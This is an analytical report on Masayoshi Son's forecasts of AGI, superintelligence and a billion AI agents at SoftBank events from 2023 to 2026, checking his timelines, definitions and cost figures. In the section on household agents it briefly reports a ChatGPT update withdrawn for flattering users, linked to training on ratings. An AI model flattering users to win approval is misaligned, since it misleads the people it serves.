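# Masayoshi Son's SoftBank World keynotes on AGI, superintelligence and AI agents, 2023–2025

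## The speaker, the event and the record of what was said

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Tokyo investment company with large holdings in technology and telecommunications. He speaks each year at SoftBank World, an event in Tokyo for corporate customers, and since 2023 he has used it to forecast when artificial intelligence will overtake people. On 4 October 2023 he predicted artificial general intelligence within ten years. In October 2024 he gave an earlier date, in July 2025 he spoke about software agents, and in July 2026 he defended the world's spending on AI against claims that it was a bubble. Over the same years SoftBank Group became one of the largest backers of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

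Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people in almost all areas, whereas older systems handle a single job, such as recognising images. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that surpasses people at every task. SoftBank's *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023), an explainer that followed the first of these keynotes, uses both terms in roughly these senses. Son adds his own multiples of human intelligence, up to ten for AGI and 10,000 for ASI. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps with little or no human direction. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and engineers use their count as a rough measure of the model's size.

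### Son as an investor

Son started SoftBank in 1981 to distribute packaged software for personal computers. In a letter to shareholders, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) recounts how the business then changed: Yahoo Japan in 1996, Vodafone's Japanese mobile network in 2006, the American carrier Sprint in 2013, and from 2017 the Vision Funds, which buy stakes in technology companies.

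Son made his name as an investor with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. SoftBank invested early, in 2000, and became the largest shareholder. Colquhoun (2023), in *Awakening the AGI God*, attributes Son's rank among the world's billionaires mainly to that stake. In the official Japanese transcript of his June 2024 shareholder meeting, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), Son says with pride that he gave Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, what was in substance its business model, and he credits Ma with carrying it out.

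The losses have been just as large. Colquhoun says Son lost $70 billion of a $78 billion fortune in one day in the dot-com crash of 2000, which is hard to believe, since the slump lasted more than two years. Son told the June 2024 meeting that the Vision Funds had been badly hurt by WeWork, the American office-rental company that filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, and by other investments. Later a shareholder asked what worried him, and he answered that he could lose a trillion yen or so (a little over $6 billion at the time) on something like WeWork, scratch his head and apologise for being a fool. He was explaining how little such a loss would threaten the company, not giving an accounting figure. A company video at the same meeting showed a cumulative gain of $16.7 billion on the first fund and a loss of $19.3 billion on the second, which left them $2.6 billion down together after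 about seven years.

Arm, the British chip designer, rescued the overall picture. SoftBank Group paid ¥3.3 trillion for it in 2016, about 40% above the market price, and critics called the premium excessive. In his letter, Son put the return by June 2024 at ¥24.6 trillion, mostly the market value of shares the group still held. He has regrets about another chip company, Nvidia. He told the meeting that a month after buying Arm, he spent a four-hour dinner at his Californian home trying to persuade Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, to let him buy the company. Huang would not agree. SoftBank later bought about 5% of Nvidia and sold it at two to four times the purchase price, long before the shares reached their heights.

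None of this is strong evidence about whether Son can predict when a new technology will arrive. His earlier technology forecasts are better evidence, and Reuters judged them mixed in a 2023 report carried by CNN. He had been largely right about the mobile internet and wrong about the "Internet of Things", the linking of everyday objects to the network. The Internet of Things was a reason for buying Arm, according to *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a school newsletter from Kita City, a Tokyo ward, that profiles entrepreneurs. The forecast disappointed but the investment still returned about tenfold, which is a good reason not to judge his forecasts by his investment returns.

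### The singularity, with a date

Son used the term "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, before he used "AGI". The underlying idea appeared in his public statements even earlier. In a message that SoftBank Group later published for investors, Son recalled that SoftBank marked its thirtieth anniversary in 2010 with a thirty-year vision of computers that learn and think on their own and connect to robots.

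Reuters wrote in October 2023 that Son had talked this way for years but had never before given a timeline, which is true only for the term AGI. Futurism reported that he predicted at an Arm conference in 2016 that the singularity would arrive within thirty years. He made the same prediction in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual gathering in Barcelona. HuffPost UK's *Softbank's Masayoshi Son Thinks AI Will Be Smarter Than Humans* gave the year as 2047. Son told the Barcelona audience that by then a chip in a shoe would be smarter than its wearer.

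Kita City's newsletter quotes Son telling the 2023 keynote audience that the singularity would arrive within the next ten years. This moved his forecast from 2047 to 2033 at the latest. He made the change less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

The Barcelona speech is also an early example of press reports giving different figures for Son's predictions. The Japan Times (2017) reported that he predicted a single chip with the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported a computer with an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100, so the first figure is 100 times the average and the second is ten times the first.

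### Two companies and two audiences

"SoftBank" can mean either of two listed companies. SoftBank Group, which Son runs, is the investment holding company that owns the stakes in Arm and OpenAI and controls the Vision Funds. SoftBank Corp. is the group's Japanese telecoms and business services company. Its president and chief executive is Junichi Miyakawa, and Son sits on its board as founder and director.

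Son and Miyakawa both give speeches at SoftBank World, usually on the same day, so a headline about "SoftBank's CEO" could refer to either. In 2023, according to SoftBank's write-up, Miyakawa said that the singularity, once expected in 2045, might arrive in 2025. Son gave a timeframe of ten years the same day. Confusing the two would attribute to Son a forecast whose date has already passed.

SoftBank Corp. hosts the event and calls it its largest for enterprise customers. The 2023 edition ran from 4 to 6 October and was the first in person since 2019, with keynotes, panels and an exhibition hall that drew thousands of visitors. The following year's lasted two days, with SB C&S, another company in the group, as co-host. Son has spoken on these four occasions since 2023:

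| Date | Occasion | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | SoftBank World 2023 | Keynote |
| 3 October 2024 | SoftBank World 2024 | Keynote |
| 16 July 2025 | SoftBank World 2025 | Session with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who joined remotely |
| 14 July 2026 | SoftBank World 2026 | Follow-up speech |

The people in the hall are mostly managers of Japanese companies, and SoftBank wants to sell them AI. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Son complained from the stage in 2023 that more than 70% of companies in Japan had banned generative AI or were thinking of banning it, and that he warned the country against losing another three decades. By 2025 SoftBank had a particular product to sell, Cristal intelligence, its business AI service with OpenAI. In a June 2025 letter on SoftBank Group's website, Son wrote that the group would test the service on its own systems and then offer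 it to other Japanese companies. A manager who believes that AGI is a few years off has a reason to buy soon, so Son has a commercial interest in his listeners accepting that forecast, though this does not make it wrong.

Each June Son addresses a different audience at SoftBank Group's annual shareholder meeting, a legal occasion with motions and votes. The company's official record of the 21 June 2024 meeting, *The 44th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders*, lists a year-end dividend of ¥22 a share and the election of nine directors, with Son winning 79% of the vote. Shareholders asked that year about share buybacks, a stock split, women on the board and Son's health. He dismissed several of these as small matters, having spent much of the morning on ASI, which he called the company's mission. A forecast of this kind is an argument to customers for adopting AI, and to shareholders for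 letting Son borrow and invest on a very large scale and tolerating swings in the share price.

Son reuses material freely between the two events, so it is easy to attribute a line to the wrong one. At the June 2026 meeting he called talk of an AI bubble an insult to AI, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026). Three weeks later he told the executives at SoftBank World that it was "a foolish question", according to Ono's *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (2026).

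### Webcasts, transcripts and translations

The June meetings are better documented in writing than the customer event. SoftBank Group's Japanese transcript of the 2024 meeting runs to 57 pages and includes the questions from the floor. The official pages for the customer event's October 2024 keynote and July 2025 SoftBank Group session with Altman offer a webcast and a legal disclaimer, but no transcript. SoftBank Corp.'s news site has published a written summary of a SoftBank World keynote in each of the four years, but those summaries cover Miyakawa's speeches.

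Most English readers therefore know Son's keynotes through news reports, whose writers had to translate his speeches and condense them to a few hundred words. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, opened by saying that "superintelligent AI" would arrive within a decade, though Son had predicted AGI in ten years and superintelligence (ASI) in twenty. Reuters distinguished the two, reporting that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as the sum total of all human intelligence and that ASI would surpass "human intelligence" by a factor of 10,000, but left out whether the second comparison was with one person or everybody.

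Kita City's newsletter quotes the 2023 keynote at length in Japanese. Son describes AGI as 人類叡智総和の10倍, ten times the sum of human wisdom, which matches the Reuters report. The newsletter gives the figure for ASI as 10,000 times the human total, so both multiples in that speech had the same baseline. It is a secondary source and may have edited his wording, but it includes the baseline for ASI, which Reuters omitted. The baseline matters because 10,000 times one person is a very different forecast from 10,000 times all of humanity.

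Son's often-quoted prediction of AI "10,000 times smarter" than humans by 2035 comes from SoftBank's shareholder meeting on 21 June 2024. It can be mistaken for a SoftBank World forecast because he told customers something similar that October. AI News (2024) reported the prediction three days after the meeting and correctly identified the occasion. It gave 2030 as the date for AI one to ten times as smart as people and 2035 for AI 10,000 times as smart.

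Neither year appears in the transcript as a date for AI. Son says there that he expects AGI within three to five years, which would be 2027 to 2029. For ASI he says 10年前後, "around ten years", which could mean slightly less or slightly more than ten. Near the end, a 22-year-old shareholder asked how to prepare, and Son replied that ASI would probably come in about ten years. His English letter of the same date also has "about ten years". Asia Business Daily's *Superintelligence Exceeding Human Intelligence by 10,000 Times to Emerge Within 10 Years*, which relays a report from the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun, has the same phrase in its text, but "within" in its headline. The 2035 deadline may have come from one of Son's slides, or from a reporter who added ten years and rounded up, but his own estimate was loose and centred on 2034.

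English-language reports of Son's October remarks used firmer wording. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away* (Hemmadi, 2024), which draws on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, reports his prediction that AI that significantly outperforms humans will exist "within a decade". Benzinga's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Predicts Artificial Superintelligence Within A Decade* also gives his forecast as within ten years. Taken literally, this sets an outer limit of October 2034, whereas "around ten years" sets no firm limit. But the Asia Business Daily headline had already made the same change to his June remarks, so the firmer wording may reflect either a change in Son's forecast over the summer or the translation.

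## When AGI and superintelligence would come, and why

Between October 2023 and February 2025, Son made four forecasts for AGI, each with an earlier date than the last. Over the same period he lowered the level of intelligence the term required, from ten times that of all humanity combined in 2023 to about that of one human brain by late 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the less demanding definition.

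Some reports of the 2023 keynote also give a date earlier than the ten-year limit. Taylor reports that Son predicted AI ten times as intelligent as all humanity by 2030. PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he predicted AGI by the end of the decade. Son may well have given both dates, since 2030 is within ten years of 2023.

At the June 2024 shareholder meeting, Son said AGI would have one to ten times human intelligence and arrive in three to five years, Quartz reported. In that October's keynote, he shortened the timeline to two or three years (Bloomberg, *SoftBank’s Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years*). Later that month, he told a conference in Riyadh that ASI would exist by 2035 and be 10,000 times smarter than a human brain (Bridge, 2024, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*). In his interview there, he defined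 AGI as "the same as the human brain", according to a translated transcript (Wallstreetcn, 2024, *Masayoshi Son*). He made his last AGI forecast in February 2025 at the Tokyo launch of Cristal intelligence, saying AGI would arrive "much earlier" than the two to three years he had predicted (*SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says AGI will arrive ‘much earlier’ than he thought*).

| Occasion | What AGI means | AGI due | What ASI means | ASI due |
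|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | 10 times the sum of all human intelligence | By 2033 (2030 in some reports) | 10,000 times the human total | About 2043 |
| Shareholder meeting, June 2024 | 1 to 10 times a human | 2027 to 2029 | 10,000 times "humans" | About 2034 |
| SoftBank World, October 2024 | No multiple in press reports | October 2026 to October 2027 | 10,000 times human intelligence | By 2034 |
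| Riyadh, October 2024 | Equal to the human brain | No date | 10,000 times the human brain | By 2035 |
| Cristal intelligence launch, February 2025 | No definition | "Much earlier" than the October 2024 dates | – | – |
| Letter to shareholders, June 2025 | – | – | AI that surpasses the human brain | Earning on a large scale by 2035 |
| Letter to shareholders, June 2026 | – | – | Intelligence far beyond the human, "guided by wisdom" | In Son's seventies, 2027 to 2037 |

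### Earlier dates and easier definitions

The biggest change came in June 2024, when Son lowered his expectations of AGI's effects. In his 2023 keynote, as quoted by Kita City, he said AGI would change every industry, education, people's outlook on life and their relations with one another. Eight months later, according to Verdict, he told shareholders that nobody would have to "change the way of living" for an AGI only modestly ahead of people. In his letter of the same day, he wrote that AGI "will only be as great as any human genius", and that it was ASI that would overturn conventional wisdom.

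Son predicted that AI would transform society by 2033 in his first forecast and around 2034 in his second, so the expected date did not get any earlier. He had first used "AGI" for the AI that would bring about this change, but later used it for a less capable system that would arrive sooner.

The cut in October 2024 looks more like a real change of mind. In under four months, Son moved the earliest date from June 2027 to October 2026 and the latest from June 2029 to October 2027, while his definition of AGI stayed close to the ability of a single human being. An obvious reason is o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI had released in September and Son praised in the keynote.

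What changed by February 2025 is less clear. The report of the "much earlier" remark says that changes in the definition of AGI could help the prediction come true, and that Sam Altman, Son's new partner, had recently explained such changes.

Miyakawa, the head of SoftBank Corp., shortened his timeline without lowering his definition of AGI. Speaking at the same event on the day of Son's October 2024 keynote, Miyakawa said that AGI, with ten times the intelligence of humanity, might arrive within a few years, and ASI, with 10,000 times, within ten years, according to SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024). If "humanity" means all people combined, Miyakawa's AGI would be billions of times more intelligent than Son's, though both men expected AGI at about the same time.

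SoftBank's write-up of Miyakawa's 2023 speech links his singularity date of 2025 to graphics processors overtaking conventional ones, a fact about chips that is weak evidence about intelligence. In 2024 he said that AI might already have reached the singularity. He gave no test for it on either occasion, so neither claim can be checked.

Son's later definitions of ASI are even looser. His June 2025 letter defines it as AI that surpasses the human brain (SoftBank, 2025). A year later, in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) added that ASI must work in harmony with human reason and morality. This condition makes the definition better as a goal but worse as a forecast, because it excludes an enormously capable machine that acts immorally.

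He also wrote there that ASI would be a tool, colleague and partner, and would not replace humans. Three weeks later, at SoftBank World, he predicted that the age of humans as "the highest life form on earth" would end, as quoted in The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* (2026). Both statements can be true only if people can be partners of something that ranks above them.

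### Ten thousand times what?

The simplest way to interpret a multiple of human intelligence is as a number of people. The AGI Son described in 2023, at ten times the intelligence of all humanity, would then equal about 80 billion people, since the world has about 8 billion. The ASI he described in Riyadh, at ten thousand times the intelligence of one person, would equal 10,000 people. On this reading, the AGI is about 8 million times greater than the ASI, although ASI is supposed to exceed AGI.

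Whether Son moved his ASI forecast earlier also depends on the baseline. In 2023 he expected 10,000 times the human total, or 80 trillion people's worth, by about 2043. If he meant the same thing in June 2024, he moved the date nine years earlier, but if he meant 10,000 times one person, he was forecasting something 8 billion times smaller. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, gives a third baseline for the June remarks, the most intelligent person on the planet.

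Son cannot have meant a headcount in Riyadh. He said there that ASI would need 200 million chips, 400 gigawatts of data centre power and $9 trillion of cumulative spending, according to the translated transcript. Divided among 10,000 people's worth of intelligence, that is $900 million a head, and it would be far cheaper to hire them. (Bridge has $900 trillion, which must be a slip, since it works out at $4.5 million a chip. Nine trillion gives $45,000.)

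The figure seems to come from a comparison with goldfish. Son told the 2023 audience that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, and that within 20 years AI would be as far ahead of people as people are of goldfish. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, when he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (Lee and Hotham, 2025) quotes him as saying "We become fish" and assuring the president that ASI would not need to eat people, since it "does not eat protein".

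The goldfish comparison is between one human brain and one goldfish brain, so it fits Son's later definition of ASI as 10,000 times a human brain but contradicts his 2023 definition of 10,000 times all humans combined. The multiple is a ratio of neurons, which measures hardware rather than ability. A person's ability at algebra, for example, can't be expressed as a multiple of a goldfish's, because a goldfish can't do algebra at all.

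IQ does not work as a unit either. A score measures how far a person is from the average, with 15 points to each standard deviation, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70. The 10,000 that Son forecast in Barcelona would be 660 standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to compare with. Miyakawa conceded part of this in 2024, when he said IQ tests would no longer be able to measure AI.

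The figure of 10,000 would have a clear meaning if it referred to speed. A system that did everything a good engineer does, 10,000 times as fast, would do a year's work, or 2,000 hours, in 12 minutes. Son has not defined ASI this way, and speed alone would not let the system solve a problem that the engineer could never solve.

In his June 2024 letter, Son suggested that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, which is the closest he came to a measurable forecast. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, so if deaths fell in proportion, the annual toll would be about 120. That could be checked, but it is a forecast about road safety, and better roads or slower driving would count towards it as much as intelligence would.

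### The argument from synapses

Son gives reasons, mostly in his 2023 and 2024 keynotes, for expecting AI to surpass people. He argues that intelligence depends on hardware and learning, that AI's hardware grows while the human brain's does not, and that nothing prevents a created thing from surpassing its creator.

Son opened the 2023 keynote with a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it the letters "abc". He said it could not learn them because the strength of an intelligence depends on both hardware, the number of neurons, and software, which is learning. For AI, the hardware is chips, and the learning is training, followed by inference, in which the model uses what it has learned.

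The number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence even among animals. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person. Son could reply that only neurons in the cortex should count, since most of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. But that would mean the arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number, and his account leaves arrangement out. His account works better as a rule of thumb for AI, where larger models with more training have usually outperformed smaller ones of the same design.

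In 2024 he turned from neurons to synapses, the connections between them. Bloomberg reported him as saying that the human brain has some 100 trillion and will have no more in 1,000 years. The figure is a common estimate, and few biologists would dispute that brains will stay about the same size. But human ability can grow without a bigger brain, especially once people have AI to help them. People with much the same brains went from stone tools to microchips through writing, schools and division of labour, and Son himself credits human progress to tools and technologies in his 2024 letter. His best answer would be that AI no longer makes people more capable once it can do the whole job and the person adds nothing.

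The weakest step in Son's argument is his claim that a model's parameters "are the equivalent to these synapses". A synapse changes with use and its effect depends on timing, whereas a parameter is a single number that stays the same after training. One synapse may therefore match many parameters or none.

Parameter count is also a bad predictor of ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, a hundredth of Son's figure for the brain, and it writes better code than most people. Son could fairly argue that if models match people at some tasks with far fewer connections, AI needs less growth than he supposed. But then reaching 100 trillion parameters, or 10,000 times that number, has no special significance.

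Taken at face value, the equivalence means that a model would need a quintillion parameters (a 1 with 18 zeros) to match the synapses in ten thousand brains. That is a million times as many as Kimi K2 has. To get there, parameter counts would have to double 20 times, or every six months for ten years.

The gain would also be much smaller than the growth in parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that when data and computing power are not limiting, a model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to its parameter count raised to the power of 0.076. Since 10,000 to the power of 0.076 is about 2, a model with 10,000 times the parameters would have about half the error. Halving the error could greatly improve what a model can do, but people wouldn't call that a 10,000-fold increase in intelligence.

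Son made a similar comparison in 2017, when he expected processors to have more transistors than the brain has neurons by 2018 (Total Telecom, 2017). He put the number of neurons at 30 billion, though the usual estimate is about 86 billion. Chips passed 30 billion transistors at around the time he predicted and 86 billion a few years later, with no particular effect either time.

Son's remaining premise, that AI can become cleverer than the people who made it, has held up best. In 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN, he said that AI now taught itself, and pointed to chess and the Japanese board game shogi, where programs already beat people. A sceptic could argue that board games have clear rules and a score, whereas a language model learns to imitate human writing and so should end up about as good as the writers. Developers have since got round the limits of imitation by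 training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives mathematics and programming something like the score in chess. Son also overstated his case by telling the audience that AI learned from public and company data in real time, since the models of 2023 learned in training and then stayed fixed.

Son wrote in 2024 that ASI would come from many AGI models forming a network and stimulating each other to improve. He also told shareholders that the models would talk to each other like neurons in a brain. A network of 10,000 AGIs, each equal to one person, would match his 10,000-fold multiple for ASI, but it would only be equivalent to a fairly large company. To exceed that, the models have to make each other better, but copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Unlike people in a company, though, they can immediately pass on everything they learn.

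These premises support the view that AI can surpass people and probably will, which many researchers held long before 2023, but none of them includes a date. To derive "two to three years", Son would need a rate of growth and a level at which AGI arrives. Bloomberg's report includes only the claim that parameters "are growing at a furious pace".

Son instead offered his own trial of OpenAI's o1. He had tried to stump it with hard questions, including how to increase his savings to ¥100 million (about $680,000) and how to extend the range of electric car batteries, and he got good answers within 45 seconds. This is weak evidence, because both questions have a large published literature, neither has one right answer, and Son was the only judge. The model is also a poor example for his argument about size, because OpenAI attributed its progress to a new kind of training and to more time spent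 on each answer. But he was right to see o1 as important, since later models improved a great deal by the same method.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Only the February 2025 forecast has a deadline that has clearly passed. It put AGI "much earlier" than October 2026, and by most definitions AGI does not exist yet. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, still expected it to take another two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* in the Free Press Journal. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to what Son meant in Riyadh.

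The window Son gave in his October 2024 keynote opened two months ago and closes in October 2027. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026), a cutoff only slightly later than Son's. Both founders work for a company that sells AI, so their agreement with Son is not quite independent support.

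Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who used to expect a longer wait, now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. Others expect it to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

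The best evidence for Son is in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). In November the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, was proved with AI. People who argued in 2023 that AI could not surpass its makers would not have predicted this. But OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Son's definition requires AI to do well in almost all areas, including those where nobody can check the answer quickly.

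In 2023 Son said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade. He was wrong, since Taylor's report of the same speech cites Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. A year later, Hemmadi still described Son as well ahead of many people in the field, and contrasted him with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken of the next few decades. Opinion has since moved a long way towards Son's. His date of 2033 now looks cautious if AGI means one capable human mind, but hardly anyone else is forecasting AGI as he defined it at the time, with ten times the intelligence of everyone alive.

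Taylor also reported two consequences that Son expected by 2030. One was AI-generated science worthy of a Nobel Prize, which has come true early. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as great an achievement. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but this is weaker support because AlphaFold was already famous when Son spoke. Son later told President Lee that ASI would win the literature prize too, but gave no date.

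The other consequence Son predicted was a complete transition to self-driving vehicles, which almost certainly won't happen on time. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles and builds about 90 million a year. Even if every vehicle built from January 2027 were self-driving, they would make up about a quarter of the total by the end of 2030 and still a minority by 2033, the later date for the 2023 forecast. Son confused when a technology works with when everyone has it, an easy mistake when forecasting from what a machine can do.

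Son's economic forecasts provide the first real test of his predictions about ASI. In his June 2025 letter, he expected that a small number of ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5% of world GDP within ten years. In July 2026, he told SoftBank World that AI-related industries would account for about 20% of world GDP in 2040, according to Ono. Statisticians could check either figure without deciding what counts as 10,000 times a human brain, but a large industry could also grow around AI that falls well short of superintelligence.

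## The plan for a billion AI agents

In October 2024, Son told SoftBank's customers that AI would soon run their households. According to Bloomberg, he expected it to monitor the family's health and call the doctor, buy groceries, choose investments and tutor young children. It would negotiate the price of a service with other agents and run a bath at the right time and temperature. He said these personal agents, as he called them, would understand their users' emotions and that their "greatest reward" would be the user's happiness.

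"Reward" here is a technical term from reinforcement learning, a method used to train many models. A program scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score has to come from something a computer can record, such as a rating or a renewed subscription, and neither is the same as happiness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A household agent would also have to please several people, and a child may be happier without the maths lesson. An agent that haggles well for one family may also leave another worse off.

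### A billion by the end of the year

At SoftBank World on 16 July 2025, Son said the SoftBank group would deploy a billion AI agents by the end of the year. Trillions more would follow, though he gave no timetable, according to heise online's *Softbank*. He estimated that it would take about 1,000 agents to replace each employee, because "employees have complex thought processes". He said most of the agents would work for other agents.

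IEEE ComSoc's *Softbank developing autonomous AI agents* adds that the agents would "self-evolve and self-replicate" to carry out parts of a task, and would be at least four times as productive as people. Son admitted the target was "challenging". His staff still had to build a toolkit for creating the agents and an operating system to coordinate them.

It is unclear whether Son wanted to replace his employees or equip them with agents. *Artificial Intelligence Agents Aren't Matching Up to the Buzz* (Thorbecke, 2025) reports that he spoke of giving workers the power of Senju Kannon, a Buddhist figure with a thousand arms, which suggests that workers would stay. At the same event, Son and Sam Altman argued that AI would create jobs nobody has yet imagined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman See No End to AI Demand* (2025).

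Son said the era of human programming was ending within the group and that agents would take over coding completely. Miyakawa, the head of SoftBank Corp., showed the same audience a version of the board game Othello that he had made in minutes by giving spoken instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This part of the plan has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

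### Forty yen a month

Son priced each agent at ¥40 (about $0.27) a month, so a billion of them would cost ¥480 billion (about $3.2 billion) a year. That is nearly half of SoftBank Corp.'s operating income for the year to March 2025, which Miyakawa's *CEO Message* gives as ¥989 billion. It is also close to the $3 billion a year that SoftBank had agreed to pay for OpenAI's technology, so Son may have arrived at ¥40 by dividing that fee among a billion agents.

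SoftBank Group had 67,229 employees in March 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *SoftBank Group Employees* (2025). At Son's ratio of 1,000 agents per employee, the group would have about 67 million agents, far short of a billion. Reaching a billion would take either a million employees or nearly 15,000 agents per employee.

A thousand agents cost ¥40,000 a month, about a tenth of average pay in Japan. Fifteen thousand cost about ¥600,000, which is more than the average worker earns. They could still be worth the money if they did the work of several people, but they would no longer be "incredibly cheap", as Son described them.

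At ¥40 (about $0.27) a month, each agent could also write little. In July 2025 OpenAI charged outside developers $8 for every million tokens, or fragments of words, that its o3 model wrote. At that price, $0.27 buys about 25,000 words, before paying for anything the model has to read. Son said the agents would be active 24 hours a day, so each could average roughly one word every two minutes. SoftBank could have used smaller models or negotiated a discount, and prices have fallen steeply in the past. But even at a hundredth of the price, each agent would average less than a word a second, so most would have to be idle most of the time.

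Son's productivity figure has a similar problem. If it takes 1,000 agents to replace one employee, each agent does a thousandth of a person's work, yet he also said agents would be at least four times as productive as people. If each agent were four times as productive as a person, a billion agents would do the work of four billion people, more than are employed worldwide. He more likely meant that 1,000 agents would do the work of four people, so a billion would do the work of four million. Even that is about 60 times SoftBank Group's workforce, and he did not explain what all the agents would do.

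### What counts as one agent

Thorbecke complains that everyone seems to define an agent differently, and reports that some Chinese firms have been accused of using the label just to profit from the hype. How hard Son's target is to reach depends on the definition. An agent could be a saved set of instructions that somebody opens now and then, a program that is currently running, or a substitute for part of a worker's labor. A company could create a billion saved instructions with a short script, but running a billion programs at once would need enormous computing power.

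SoftBank's own examples show that the number of agents depends on how they are counted. *AI Agents Will Create True Value as “Digital Labor”*, SoftBank's write-up of Miyakawa's 2025 speech, describes a call centre system that handles requests such as changes to a travel booking. Several specialised agents check availability, propose plans and manage customer data, while another program coordinates them. A customer would count the whole system as one agent, but an engineer might count five or six.

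Three weeks before the keynote, in his June 2025 letter for SoftBank Group, *It all began with a photo*, Son wrote that he aimed to launch "one of the world's largest AI agents" across the company by the end of the year, starting with 2,500 business systems such as payroll and inventory. In the mid-July keynote, he described a billion agents rather than one. If both descriptions refer to the same project, that is 400,000 agents for each system.

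### What SoftBank built

SoftBank Corp. had started making agents before Son announced his target. At a staff assembly in June 2025, Miyakawa demonstrated that anyone could build one in ten minutes, and asked every employee to make 100 by the end of August. By the time of his July speech, 20,000 employees had made 900,000, an average of 45 each. By the end of August the total had passed 2.5 million, according to a December 2025 article by SoftBank. If the same 20,000 people made them all, they averaged more than 125 each, above the target of 100.

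SoftBank Corp.'s 2.5 million agents were only 0.25% of Son's target of a billion. The comparison is slightly unfair because the target covered the whole group, but SoftBank Corp. and its subsidiaries employ most of the group's people. If each agent took ten minutes to create, a billion would take about 167 million hours, or about 2,500 hours for every employee in the group, which is more than a working year. Son's plan therefore needed agents that could copy themselves, and once agents can do that, their number indicates very little about how much useful work they do.

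Miyakawa told employees he wanted them to "become familiar with the process", and the project office described its job as motivating people to try. He never presented the drive as a way of replacing labour. It seems to have worked as training. In a September survey with 9,207 replies, nearly 90% said they understood generative AI better and about 80% said they could clearly see how to use it in future. However, people who enjoyed the exercise were probably more likely to reply. SoftBank's article also has no figures for how many agents anyone used a second time, or for hours or money saved. One employee commented that the next step was to make "higher-quality agents".

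The evidence of usefulness is better for a few individual systems. Miyakawa described an agent that combines a car's recorded driving data with precise satellite positioning to report on a traffic accident in hours, while an investigation in Japan usually takes more than four months. Another turns rough material into company slides in minutes. Both came out of internal contests that had drawn more than 210,000 entries, which suggests that only a small share of agents are good. These are the company's own claims, made to prospective customers, but an insurer could easily check the one about accident reports.

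In March 2026 SoftBank announced a platform of agents for running its telecoms network (SoftBank, 2026). One agent detects and analyses a fault, then passes the result to another, which chooses a response and carries it out. This is much closer to what Son described than a saved prompt is. The company expects faster responses and less dependence on skilled staff, but the announcement doesn't report any measured benefits.

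SoftBank seems never to have reported a result for its target of a billion agents. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank Group's finance chief, repeated the target in August 2025 and said "we are working so hard to reach the goal", according to the interpreted transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He told a questioner that this was the group's first attempt at such a project. His first results presentation after the deadline, in SoftBank Group's *2026年3月期 第3四半期 決算説明会* (2026), covers OpenAI at length but does not mention the billion agents.

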